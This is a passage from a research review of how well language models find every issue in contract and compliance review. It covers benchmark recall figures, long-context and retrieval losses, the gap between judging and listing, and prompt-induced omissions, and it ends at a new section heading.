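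GPT-5.4's 77.9% is higher than its 65.4% on ContractScrub, as expected if closed checks are easier, but the two tests cover different problems and count them differently. CUAD offers a better comparison because its contracts come from the same collection as ContractScrub's. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, an older text-extraction model recovered 82.0% of the labelled passages when asked a separate question for each type of clause. Much newer models recovered less in ContractScrub. The older model's recall came with many unnecessary answers, but the result still suggests that the task matters more here than the contracts do.

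A closed check can also fail silently, as when models wrongly answered "no related clause" in the 2025 tests by Liu and colleagues. But such an error concerns a named clause, so a reader who doubts the answer knows what to search for. A reader of an open review that omits the clause has no such starting point.

AIReg-Bench, like *ReCon*, tests only judgement. Gurnaney describes it as a set of 120 samples that experts have annotated for compliance with articles of the European Union's AI Act. Suppose a company's file breaches four articles. If a tester names each article in turn and the model correctly finds a breach every time, it gets a perfect score. The same model might report only two of the four if someone asked what was wrong with the file. The test also would not show whether the model notices problems outside the named articles.

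### How many issues do people find?

*Thomson* reports scores only for models, so it does not show how a model that finds 65% of the issues compares with a single lawyer on ContractScrub. One lawyer working under time pressure would probably miss some of the errors that nine lawyers marked and planted.

Direct comparisons between lawyers and models mostly use closed checks, in which reviewers are given the points to look for. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) used ten real procurement contracts and a review playbook, a standard list of points that lawyers check. The playbook makes the comparison fair and realistic, since many legal teams use one, but it also means that neither the lawyers nor the models had to work out what to look for.

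Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark* has a similar limitation, because the lawyers and the product it compared answered set questions and did not have to work out what to ask. Harvey, a legal AI company, gave the same contracts and questions to transactional lawyers and to its own product. Its researchers settled disagreements, checked a sample of the matching answers in case both sides were wrong, and scored both against the settled answers. This is better than assuming that the lawyers are always right, but Harvey's own staff decided which answers were correct.

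Evidence on open review comes from other fields. In Piccioli and colleagues' study of Italian tax judgments, one specialist listed 79% of the issues the other had found, while the model found 60%. In Zhang and colleagues' software study, the original human reviewers found far fewer of the issues in the final key, but nobody had asked them for a complete list, so the result doesn't fairly measure what they could find.

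The mathematical papers also suggest that specialists miss issues. Most of the issues in that key came to light because authors corrected their own work, so the authors had missed them in the first version. *K2-Horizon* also notes that such issues can survive refereeing for years. GPT-6 Astra therefore found 77.4% of a set of issues, most of which specialists had already overlooked at least once. The human results are too scattered to give a general figure for people, but they show that human reviewers can't realistically be expected to find every issue.

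### Do newer models find more?

On TrustBench, recall rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 71% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5.5. In the mathematical test, GPT-6 Astra's recall was 23 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Astra's longer lists and higher reasoning setting probably account for part of the difference.

Models seem to have improved quickly at this task. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them. A year later, GPT-6 Astra found 95.7% of the serious issues in the mathematical preprints. The papers and answer keys differ, so the increase doesn't measure progress, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

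In LegalOn's tests, GPT-5.5 had almost the same recall as GPT-5.4 but produced 34% more false positives. New versions are not always better, so a company that upgrades its model should repeat its own tests.

The scores on contracts are also older than the scores on mathematics. The ContractScrub results in *Thomson* do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they may understate what the newest models would find. However, Opus 5.5 covered less than half of the points on the Japanese test, so at least one recent model still leaves much out of a contract review.

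### Why the results differ

The table compares the main tests. The figures for issues are averages or ranges, and the TrustBench figure is the rough estimate given earlier.

| Test | What the model reads | What it has to find | Issues per document or task | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ContractScrub*, scores from *Thomson* | A full contract | Every instance of one category | 69 across nine categories | 65% |
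| TrustBench, by Gurnaney | One to eight short documents | Gaps in one named control | About 5 | 94% |
| MathErrataBench, in *K2-Horizon* | A full paper | Any mathematical issue | 3.6 | 77% |
| Japanese clauses, by Shin | One clause and a scenario | Risks and points to negotiate | 3 to 6 | 48% |
| Contract guidelines, by LegalOn | A contract | Whether it meets one guideline | One decision | 78% |

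Text length may contribute to the misses in ContractScrub, but the Japanese test has the shortest texts and the lowest recall. The number of issues probably matters too. A model that stops after ten findings can report every issue in a typical TrustBench task but would miss most of those in a ContractScrub contract.

The effect of subtlety is harder to quantify. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored zero at TrustBench's second-easiest level because they missed one subtle gap in a single document. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes ten kinds of planted flaw, including missing clauses, contradictions between sections and a deadline written as "fifteen (30)" days. It reports that leading models, tested on more than 7,500 altered contracts, often missed subtle errors and had even more trouble explaining why those errors mattered legally.

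Some issues are subtle only because the reviewer needs outside knowledge. A reviewer can spot the contradiction in "fifteen (30)" from the text alone, but will miss the risk in the Japanese trademark clause unless they think of the Trademark Act. A short, clearly written document can therefore still contain issues that a model will miss.

Tests also differ in how much direction they give the model. *Thomson* includes results from FaithEval, in which the supplied documents contradict each other and the model must point out the conflict. Qwen3.5 397B scored 99.3% on FaithEval but 40.9% on ContractScrub, which also includes inconsistencies. FaithEval uses a question to lead the model to the conflict, while a model reviewing a contract must decide for itself which of many passages to compare.

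The scoring method can widen or narrow all these gaps. ContractScrub requires the location of every occurrence, while TrustBench accepts keywords. Gurnaney's F1 score discourages long lists, which the mathematical test allows without penalty. Penalizing each of GPT-6 Astra's dozen unmatched reports per paper would have reduced its lead and might have eliminated it.

None of these tests changes one factor while keeping the others fixed, so they can't show how much each contributes, but they can help a team set realistic expectations. Giving a model a few short records and one control to check resembles TrustBench, where the best models missed few gaps. A team that uploads a long contract and wants every drafting error is closer to ContractScrub, and should expect the model to miss about a third of them.

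## Does a longer document make a model miss more?

A model usually misses more in a longer document, but the page count is only part of the reason. In recent experiments, accuracy fell most when the extra text competed with the passage the model needed, or when the task drew on many scattered passages. This loss is generally called *long-context degradation*, and its size also depends on how the review tool delivers the file to the model.

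### How a long file reaches the model

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Several current models have windows of up to a million tokens, as Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Context Length*, which is enough for well over a thousand pages. A review tool can handle a long file in three ways:

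- It can give the model the whole file.
- It can cut the file into pieces, have the model review each piece and merge the results.
- It can search the file for passages that resemble a question and give the model only the best matches. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

When a model reads the whole file, the passage it needs competes with all the other text for *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much each token influences the output. The weights add up to 1. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the needed passage as:

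weight = e^s ÷ (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

Suppose a relevant passage is a single token with a relevance score of 10, and 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 0. Under softmax attention, the passage gets 96% of the attention. Adding one near-copy that also scores 10 lowers that share to 49%, and adding four lowers it to 20%. It would take about 22,000 more unrelated tokens to lower the share as much as a single near-copy does. Real models calculate many sets of these weights, so this is only a sketch, but it shows why a little similar text can draw more attention away from a passage than a large amount of unrelated text.

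Cutting the file into pieces creates a different problem. If clause 2 defines "Affiliate" and clause 31 uses the word in a way that breaks a rule, a model that sees only clause 31 may have no reason to object. Contradictions are even easier to miss. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding every contradiction among 100 documents can require 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair. If a tool cuts a file of 100 sections into ten pieces of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of sections appear in the same piece, so the model never sees the other 91% together.

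A search can lose an issue before the model has read anything, because a model cannot flag a passage it never received.

### Finding one fact and using the whole text

Early tests of long inputs asked a model to find one fact hidden in a long text. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of the input than when it was near either end. RULER, a harder set of search tasks from 2024, showed that most models could use no more than half of their advertised context window.

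Those results mostly no longer apply to the best models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated, meaning that frontier models score too well for it to separate them. In a harder test called MRCR, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% for conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for those up to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The newest model can therefore find a specified item among similar ones in a very long text, but an open review doesn't specify which item to find.

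Tasks that need the whole text remain harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* notes that frontier models do not yet score near the maximum on OOLONG, a benchmark that tests counts and other totals across a whole collection of text. Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on 22 tasks. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks it could solve in a single pass, such as finding a fact, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks that required comparing items with one another, such as finding all contradictions. A larger model would probably score higher at every length, but the number of comparisons would grow just as fast with the length of the input.

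Larger models also lose accuracy on long documents that fit in their context windows. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), every model that read the documents directly did worse on longer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) suggests that people handle long documents better. Human summaries of scientific papers scored higher than the models' summaries on informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third.

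The clearest evidence of outright omission comes from tasks that involve copying records out of business documents. In *ExtractBench*, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems 370 documents, including fund holdings and lists of creditors, with a form to fill in for each document. The table shows the systems' F1 scores.

| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 27.9% |
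| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 35.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% |

The systems that failed on long documents mostly dropped whole records rather than misreading the ones they returned. In a compliance review, these would be silent omissions, since every record left on the list can be correct. On tables of more than a thousand rows, Gemini scored 1.5%. Codex and Claude Code held up better, probably because they are agents that can reopen the document, write code to process it and check their own output. They also cost far more, 16 to 28 cents per page compared with a cent or less for the first two. The researchers work for the company behind LlamaExtract, which ranked first, so its ranking needs more caution than the general pattern.

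### Does the position of an issue matter?

The position of evidence in a text still affects the accuracy of some recent models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from fixed options, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle. These texts are short by current standards, so the effect isn't limited to very long documents.

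Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) generated 200 artificial reports, averaging 51 pages, for *SynthDocBench*. They gave models images of the pages and asked 1,788 questions. For the 597 questions about reading a chart, they compared accuracy by the chart's position in the report.

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
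| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% |

The middle third of the document was the hardest for five of the eight models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse towards the end, and InternVL3-78B showed almost no effect. The paper's abstract reports only six models and a steepest fall of 8.3 points, but the full results show a fall of 11.7 points for Claude. A human reviewer therefore can't make up for every model's misses by rereading the same part of the document.

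The way the software presented the pages affected accuracy much more than position did. Gemini's overall accuracy was 36.9% when each image held one page and 79.2% when each held ten. GPT-4o answered 36.0% of the complex questions correctly from images and 79.8% from extracted text, although it did worse on charts with text. If a company uploads scanned contracts, the model could miss more issues because of a poor file format than because of the contracts' length.

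### Is it the length or the competing text?

Longer documents contain more text and also more text that resembles what the model is looking for. Liu tried to separate the two using five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies normally use for reviews. Each trial hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. Liu kept the length and the statement's position fixed and changed what surrounded it:

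- *Neutral filler* consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- *Competing text* consisted of statements in the same form, with the subject drawn at random from 51 nouns.
- *Masked filler* was hidden from the model's attention but still counted towards the distance between the statement and the question.

With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 for four of the five models at up to 4,000 tokens, and for one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at up to 32,000. With competing text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across 126,473 shorter trials on all five models, the attention left on the statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance suffered, while length explained 2% to 8%.

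Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same subject. In the shorter trials, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without any such statements and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements that shared only the format had almost no effect. At 32,000 tokens, the competing text contained an average of about 50 conflicting codes for the river.

This makes the collapse less surprising. If a text gives 50 different codes for the river, even a careful person couldn't tell from the text which one the tester chose as correct. A good reviewer would report that the codes conflict, but the test gave no credit for that. The results show how competing codes disrupt a model's search for an answer, but not how well a model would notice the conflict.

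Liu measured attention without changing it, so those trials don't prove that lost attention caused the errors. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, provide some evidence that lost attention can cause errors. Their small model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from a collection of 500, but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000, about a million tokens. When they changed how the model distributed its attention, accuracy on the larger collection rose to 20.0%.

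Evidence also suggests that length alone lowers accuracy. In 2025, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that it could not draw attention away from the relevant text, and accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Liu repeated the experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with two models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens.

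Liu objects that masking is not a fair test of length, because it leaves a long gap in the numbering of token positions, and such gaps never occur in training. In the search for secret codes, scores fell 46 points at 32,000 tokens when the filler was masked, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. But Liu did not run MMLU with visible filler beyond about 4,000 tokens, so the objection remains unproven for reasoning tasks. Even at that length, blank padding lowered one model's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

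Qin and colleagues studied more realistic material, with 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length within the same kind of task, holding other features constant. Scores were 1.7 points lower for the longer texts, 2.1 points lower for questions that needed a larger share of the text, and 1.6 points lower for questions that needed more reasoning steps. The drop with length was 2.0 points when the evidence was scattered and 1.1 points when it was close together. Qin and colleagues call the loss on scattered evidence sharp in their abstract, but these differences are small. The comparison is also observational and covers only the middle half of the lengths within each task, so it is weaker evidence about a jump from 10 pages to 500.

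Together, the studies suggest that adding irrelevant pages does limited harm to a simple search. The harm grows when the pages contain rival answers or when the model must combine many parts of the file.

### Why regulatory text may be a hard case

Contracts and regulations often contain many provisions that are nearly the same. A supplier agreement might require notice within 30 days in clause 8, 60 days in clause 19 and 10 business days in an annex, each for a different event. A model checking the notice period for a data breach has to distinguish the provision that applies from two similar ones. Amended contracts are probably harder to check, since old and new versions of a term can appear in the same file.

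This comparison is an inference, because Liu used one artificial task and no legal text. In Liu's results, statements that shared only a format hardly affected accuracy, so standard wording repeated about different subjects may do little harm. The danger is probably greatest where several passages give different values for what looks like the same thing, and those are often the passages a compliance reviewer most needs to compare.

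### What a search leaves out

Searching for relevant passages reduces the competing text but may also leave out the evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured this with 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question needed two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 256-token passages, ranked the passages by similarity to the question and recorded which facts appeared in the top matches.

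| Passages retrieved | Questions with at least one needed fact | Questions with every needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

With ten passages, the model would be missing at least one fact for 81% of the questions, but a developer who checks only whether the search finds something relevant would be satisfied. In a compliance review, the search might return the clause that promises encryption but not the annex that exempts backups, so the model could not report that the two conflict.

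In another test, Banerjee and colleagues found that the amount of text a search must return also grows with the file. To cover the evidence for questions that required two steps of reasoning, a search had to return 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and over 202,000 characters of a million-character text, about a fifth in both cases. When the million-character text also contained a second needed fact, full coverage took 920 passages. A tool that always retrieves ten passages therefore covers a smaller share of the evidence as files get longer, and its users see no change in how it works.

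A model may also miss information when a search finds the right section but returns only part of it. *ChronoDossier* (2026) tested models on questions about personal profiles. When models received retrieved excerpts, accuracy was 26 to 34 points lower for 10,000-word profiles than for 1,000-word ones, but only 4 points lower when they received the full text. The search found the correct section every time, but the excerpts included over 80% of that section in short profiles and only 8% in long ones. The profiles and questions differed between lengths, so length may not explain the whole drop.

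Retrieved passages also lose information about where they came from. Banerjee and colleagues asked models about one research paper in a set of 11, identifying it by an author's surname or a few words of its title. All five frontier models did better with the full set than with retrieved paragraphs. With only the paragraphs, they wrongly declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full set. A compliance tool that did the same might report that a policy contains no relevant provision when it has one that the search missed.

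*ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system for finding gaps between regulations and company policies. In a banking example involving a change to the Basel III liquidity rules, a plain similarity search ranked one needed paragraph seventh, but the system kept only the top five results. The search also failed to retrieve a related provision of the European Union's capital rules. The system recovered both by using a map of links between regulations. Without the map, the model would have assessed the policy against an incomplete set of rules.

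A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes how a language model can pick out the passages of a prospectus most likely to matter, so that bank supervisors can compare the terms of a bank's capital instrument with the regulation. This saves reading, but supervisors may never see an unusual term outside the selected passages.

### The Philippine policy study

When the rules do not fit in a model's context window, a tool has to search or cut them. Yamzon, Garcia and colleagues, in *LLM-Based Detection of Policy-Regulation Conflicts in Philippine Financial Compliance*, compared 323 internal policies with four regulatory manuals of 59,000 to 1.5 million tokens. They tested a standard search against RAPTOR, which also builds a tree of summaries so the search can find broader themes as well as individual passages.

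More than a third of the conflicts each method reported were wrong. Precision was 62.07% for the standard search and 63.33% for RAPTOR, a difference well within chance. RAPTOR's outputs were more faithful to the sources and it used about 23% fewer prompt tokens, but expert evaluators found the standard search's outputs more readable.

The abstract doesn't report recall, so a bank could use this result to learn how much checking the findings would need, but not whether either method found most of the conflicts.

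### What applies to compliance review

The results on dropped records probably apply most directly to compliance review, because access logs, asset registers and supplier lists resemble the long tables in *ExtractBench*. The retrieval losses should also apply when a breach depends on several passages. They may be worse in an open review, because a similarity search looks for passages that resemble the question, and "What is wrong with this file?" resembles no particular clause. Someone must first break it into narrower questions, and the search won't cover any topic they leave out.

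There is little direct evidence on whether a longer document makes a model miss more. *CTRAG* (2026) notes that relatively little research has looked at how search settings and document splitting jointly affect compliance checks. *RegExtract* (2026) tested the effect of trimming regulatory documents before extracting information from them, but its 20 documents were so short that ten large passages often covered the whole text. The experiment therefore could not show what happens with a file of several hundred pages.

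None of these studies measured how recall changes when the same compliance issues appear in files of different lengths. A tester could measure this with contracts like those in ContractScrub, by planting identical defects and adding either unrelated pages or genuine clauses on similar subjects. Giving the model each version whole, in pieces and through a search would separate the effects of length, competing text and retrieval. A company could run a small version of this test on its own files before assuming that a tool's recall on ten-page agreements will hold for a 300-page one.

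## Why does a model leave out an issue it can recognise?

A model may correctly answer "no" to "does this contract set a deadline for reporting a data breach?", yet omit the missing deadline when asked to list everything wrong with the contract. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks and found that models judge single candidates much better than they produce complete lists. Long sets of instructions and requests for only the main issues cause further omissions.

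### One decision or many

To judge whether a candidate x fits a rule, a model makes one decision:

answer "yes" if p(yes | rule, x) > ½

Here p(yes | rule, x) is the probability that the model gives to "yes" after reading the rule and the candidate. A list requires a series of choices, and the probability of writing a particular list is the product of all of them:

p(list) = p(e₁ | rule) × p(e₂ | rule, e₁) × … × p(eₖ | rule, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × p(stop | rule, e₁, …, eₖ)

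- e₁ to eₖ are the items on the list, in the order the model writes them.
- p(e₂ | rule, e₁) is the probability of writing the second item, given the rule and the first item. Each later item depends in the same way on everything already written.
- p(stop | rule, e₁, …, eₖ) is the probability of ending the list after item k.

The second formula does not make the model consider every candidate. If the missing deadline never comes up as the next item, the model makes no yes-or-no decision about it.

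A model can also end its list too soon. Suppose a contract has 34 errors, the average in ContractScrub, and a model writes only correct findings but has a 5% chance of stopping after each one. It would reach the 34th error in 18% of reviews and list about 16 errors on average. If the contract had only five errors, the model would list all of them in 81% of reviews. Real stopping probabilities change as a list grows, so these figures are only illustrative.

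### Listing words and numbers

Chen and colleagues tested models on 240 tasks for which every correct answer was known. Each task gave a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version, the model listed all the words that fitted the rule. In another, it judged each word in a separate question. In a third, it wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers ran on the words. The table shows F1 scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model.

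| Parameters | Listing the words | Judging each word | Writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| 7 billion | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| 14 billion | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| 72 billion | 0.483 | 0.769 | not tested |

Larger models did better at both listing and judging, but the gap between the two remained. Even judging was fairly hard here, probably because models read tokens rather than letters. The gap is clearer in a test with numbers. When the rules were "even", "prime", "over 50" and "divisible by 3", the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 for judging but only 0.699 for listing.

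The near-perfect programs show that the models understood the rules, but each rule was in the prompt, so the models only had to restate it as code.

The answer format explains part of the gap. When the 14-billion-parameter model had to mark every word true or false, which removes the decision about when to stop, its score rose from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below its judging score. The 72-billion-parameter model gained much more from a similar change. It scored 0.714 when it labelled every word in one answer, almost the same as when it judged the words separately.

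Chen and colleagues tested whether models leave things out because companies train them to give short answers, by comparing versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from before and after that training. With the same prompt, the two scored almost the same (0.384 and 0.382). The correct lists averaged 4.9 words, while the earlier version averaged 8.5 and the later one 6.8. Both versions therefore omitted correct words and added wrong ones, and their low scores reflect both errors. The experiment is good evidence that listing is hard, but weak evidence that models stop too early.

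Omissions made up a larger share of the errors in a set of school-test answer keys that models had written for real use. A commercial evaluator attributed 316 errors to missing valid answers and 33 to wrong answers in the key. But when rerun, it repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts on this type of question, so the ratio is at best a rough estimate.

Judging isn't always the easier task, either. Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which models were better at writing a check for a program than at deciding whether an existing check was correct. But the difficulty in a review is producing a complete set, which writing one check doesn't require.

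### Finding errors in a finished list

Chen and colleagues tested whether a second look at the list would remedy omissions. They gave models 240 lists of synonyms in three versions: a correct one, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. The models had to propose words to remove and add.

| Parameters | Extra words caught | Missing words recovered | Unneeded additions per correct list |
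|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

A model can catch an extra word just by judging the words it is given, but it has to think of a missing word before it can add it. The largest model recovered more missing words, but it also proposed far more additions to lists that were already correct. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms, because the dictionary behind the answer key is incomplete.

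GPT-5.1 did better on the earlier word task, in which it could see all 15 candidates. It caught 94.3% of the extra words and recovered 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the correct lists and additions to 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction may be too strict, since a model that adds an unneeded word to a correct list would not necessarily guess the right word when one is missing.

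On the word task, combining 16 lists from the 72-billion-parameter model raised its recall to 84%, from 54% with one list. In another experiment, models combined ten of their own lists and then judged each item to remove mistakes. The results were no better overall than a single attempt, because the combined lists held at most 55% of the correct items and the models were poor judges of their own suggestions.

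### Which compliance rules are compact?

Most of these results come from open models that answered in one pass. The gap between judging and listing can almost disappear when a model uses *test-time reasoning*, working through the problem before it answers. On the word task, reasoning reduced the gap from 0.259 to 0.008 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.080 to 0.035 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues attribute these reductions to the task's compact rule, which a model can apply to each candidate in turn.

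Reasoning helped less reliably without such a rule. In another task, models read a description of a program and wrote tests meant to accept every correct version of it. Reasoning cut Opus's gap from 0.274 to 0.096, but GPT-5.1 showed no improvement. The tests failed mostly because they contained wrong expected results or invented requirements, which is a different fault from forgetting an item.

In compliance work, a rule is compact in this sense if the reviewer can identify every candidate and apply a fixed test to each.

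| Request | Candidates | Test | Compact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find former employees who still have access | Names on the list of leavers | Is the account closed? | Yes |
| Find undefined terms | Capitalised terms in the contract | Is there a definition? | Yes |
| Check for a breach-reporting deadline | One named provision | Is there a deadline? | Yes, once someone has named it |
| Find security measures that are inadequate for the risk | No fixed list | Depends on judgement | No |
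| Report anything that is missing | No fixed list | Depends on what the contract should contain | No |

A compact rule does not guarantee a complete list. Even the best models missed many of ContractScrub's drafting errors, which include undefined terms. Chen and colleagues showed their models 15 candidates in a row, but a contract reviewer has to find the candidates first, which is harder in a long document. For the last two requests in the table, a team could ask a model to write a checklist and then check each entry. But the checklist may also be incomplete, and any requirement missing from it will go unchecked.

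According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model does not use its thinking mode unless the developer turns it on. A review tool that keeps this default could therefore lose much of the benefit that reasoning brought in these experiments.

### Deciding when a search is complete

An open review gives the model no signal that it has found everything. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 900 web-research questions, many of which ask for a complete list. An agent has to judge whether a missing item does not exist or has not been found yet. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, gave exactly the right answer to 66.1% of the questions. On another 10.3% it found every correct item but added wrong ones, so agents can search too long as well as too little. The agents date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones would probably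 score higher.

GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly contained all the data, reported that it could not open the file and stopped. This failure would have been easy for a user to notice. Gemini could not open the file either, so it searched elsewhere and returned a partly correct answer. That answer was more useful in one way, but a reader might more easily mistake it for a complete one.

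In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tended to accept the first defensible explanation and write its report after one shallow pass. A separate control program made it continue, which in one run led it to try combinations it had skipped, although its final answer stayed the same. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) defines what counts as enough evidence before each step begins. A compliance team could do this for a named requirement, for example by requiring a search of all four annexes for exemptions from encryption. The team would find it much harder to define enough evidence for "any other problems".

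### Long lists of instructions

A model given a long list of requirements doesn't have to think of them itself, but it may still drop some. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with a test called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

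A model could fail by leaving a word out or by changing its form, such as writing "accountable" for "accountability". As the lists grew, omissions became far more common than changed forms. With 500-word lists, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every changed form. Most models' reports remained coherent despite the missing words, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) notes that software that relies on models similarly gets no error message when a model drops an instruction.

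Newer models have largely solved the original test. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated it and found that new models included all 500 words. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize reports that it had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000.

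This is a large improvement, but including words listed in the prompt is much easier than finding an unnamed issue, because the model can tell from the list what to include and when it has finished. To find an unnamed issue, the model must work out what the standard requires, locate the relevant passages and notice that they fall short. Working through a list of 500 named compliance checks is between the two in difficulty. The newest models can probably keep track of all 500, but a table with 500 rows marked "compliant" doesn't show that the model examined the evidence for each one.

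Other kinds of instruction still cause trouble even when there are fewer of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a study that gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. At 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect answer in only about 2% of cases. In Kutomanov's own experiment, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, replaced words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%.

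Instructions can also conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested up to ten instructions at once and found that such conflicts were an important cause of the decline in instruction following. A review prompt can easily contain one, for example by asking for every breach and a one-page answer.

### Omissions caused by the request

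Sometimes a model finds an issue and leaves it out because of how the user worded the request. In its guide, Anthropic warns developers about this in software review. If the prompt includes "only report high-severity issues", "be conservative" or "don't nitpick", Claude Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and identify the faults, but leave out those it considers too minor. Precision usually rises, while measured recall can fall. The guide gives no figures and covers only one model, but the same thing could easily happen in a contract review.

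In its guide, Anthropic suggests asking the model for every issue, including minor and uncertain ones, with a severity and confidence rating for each. A later step can remove the unimportant ones. If the model has to filter its own findings, Anthropic recommends giving it a concrete threshold instead of a word like "important". For a contract, that might be "report anything that changes a payment, a deadline or a party's liability".

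A model may also leave out an issue because the request, read literally, doesn't cover it. The guide describes Opus 4.8 as very literal, especially at low effort settings, and advises developers to state when an instruction applies to every section. If a user asks for missing deadlines in the supplier's obligations, the model may therefore not report those missing from the customer's obligations.

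Asking for "the main issues" hides the rest in a similar way, and this may have happened in Piccioli and colleagues' study of tax judgments. Software can impose such a limit without the user knowing. Qodo's code-review tool originally limited each review to five suggestions, with the most severe first. On a contract with 34 errors, a limit of five would keep recall below 15% even if the model had found them all.

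Limits on output length can also make a model leave out issues it recognises. If each finding takes 150 tokens and the tool allows 4,000, the list can hold only 26. Readers can tell that something is missing if the list breaks off mid-sentence, but they may not notice if the model shortens the list to fit. Reasoning can also use up the token limit. In the longest of Arize's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output budget on reasoning and returned little or no report.

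The list of findings looks the same whether the model overlooked an issue or found it and left it out. When a team discovers a missed issue, it can ask the model about it directly, and ask similar questions about sound clauses so that the question doesn't give away the answer. If the model recognises the issue and finds no problem with the sound clauses, the omission probably came from the request or from the difficulty of producing a complete list. A different prompt may then help more than a model with better legal knowledge.

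## Can a model notice that something is missing?

A reviewer may need to notice that a contract lacks a required clause, or that another model's report lacks a finding. In recent tests, models were much worse at noticing missing text than wrong text. They improved when they worked through a checklist of specific items, but still overlooked most omissions.

### Finding deleted lines

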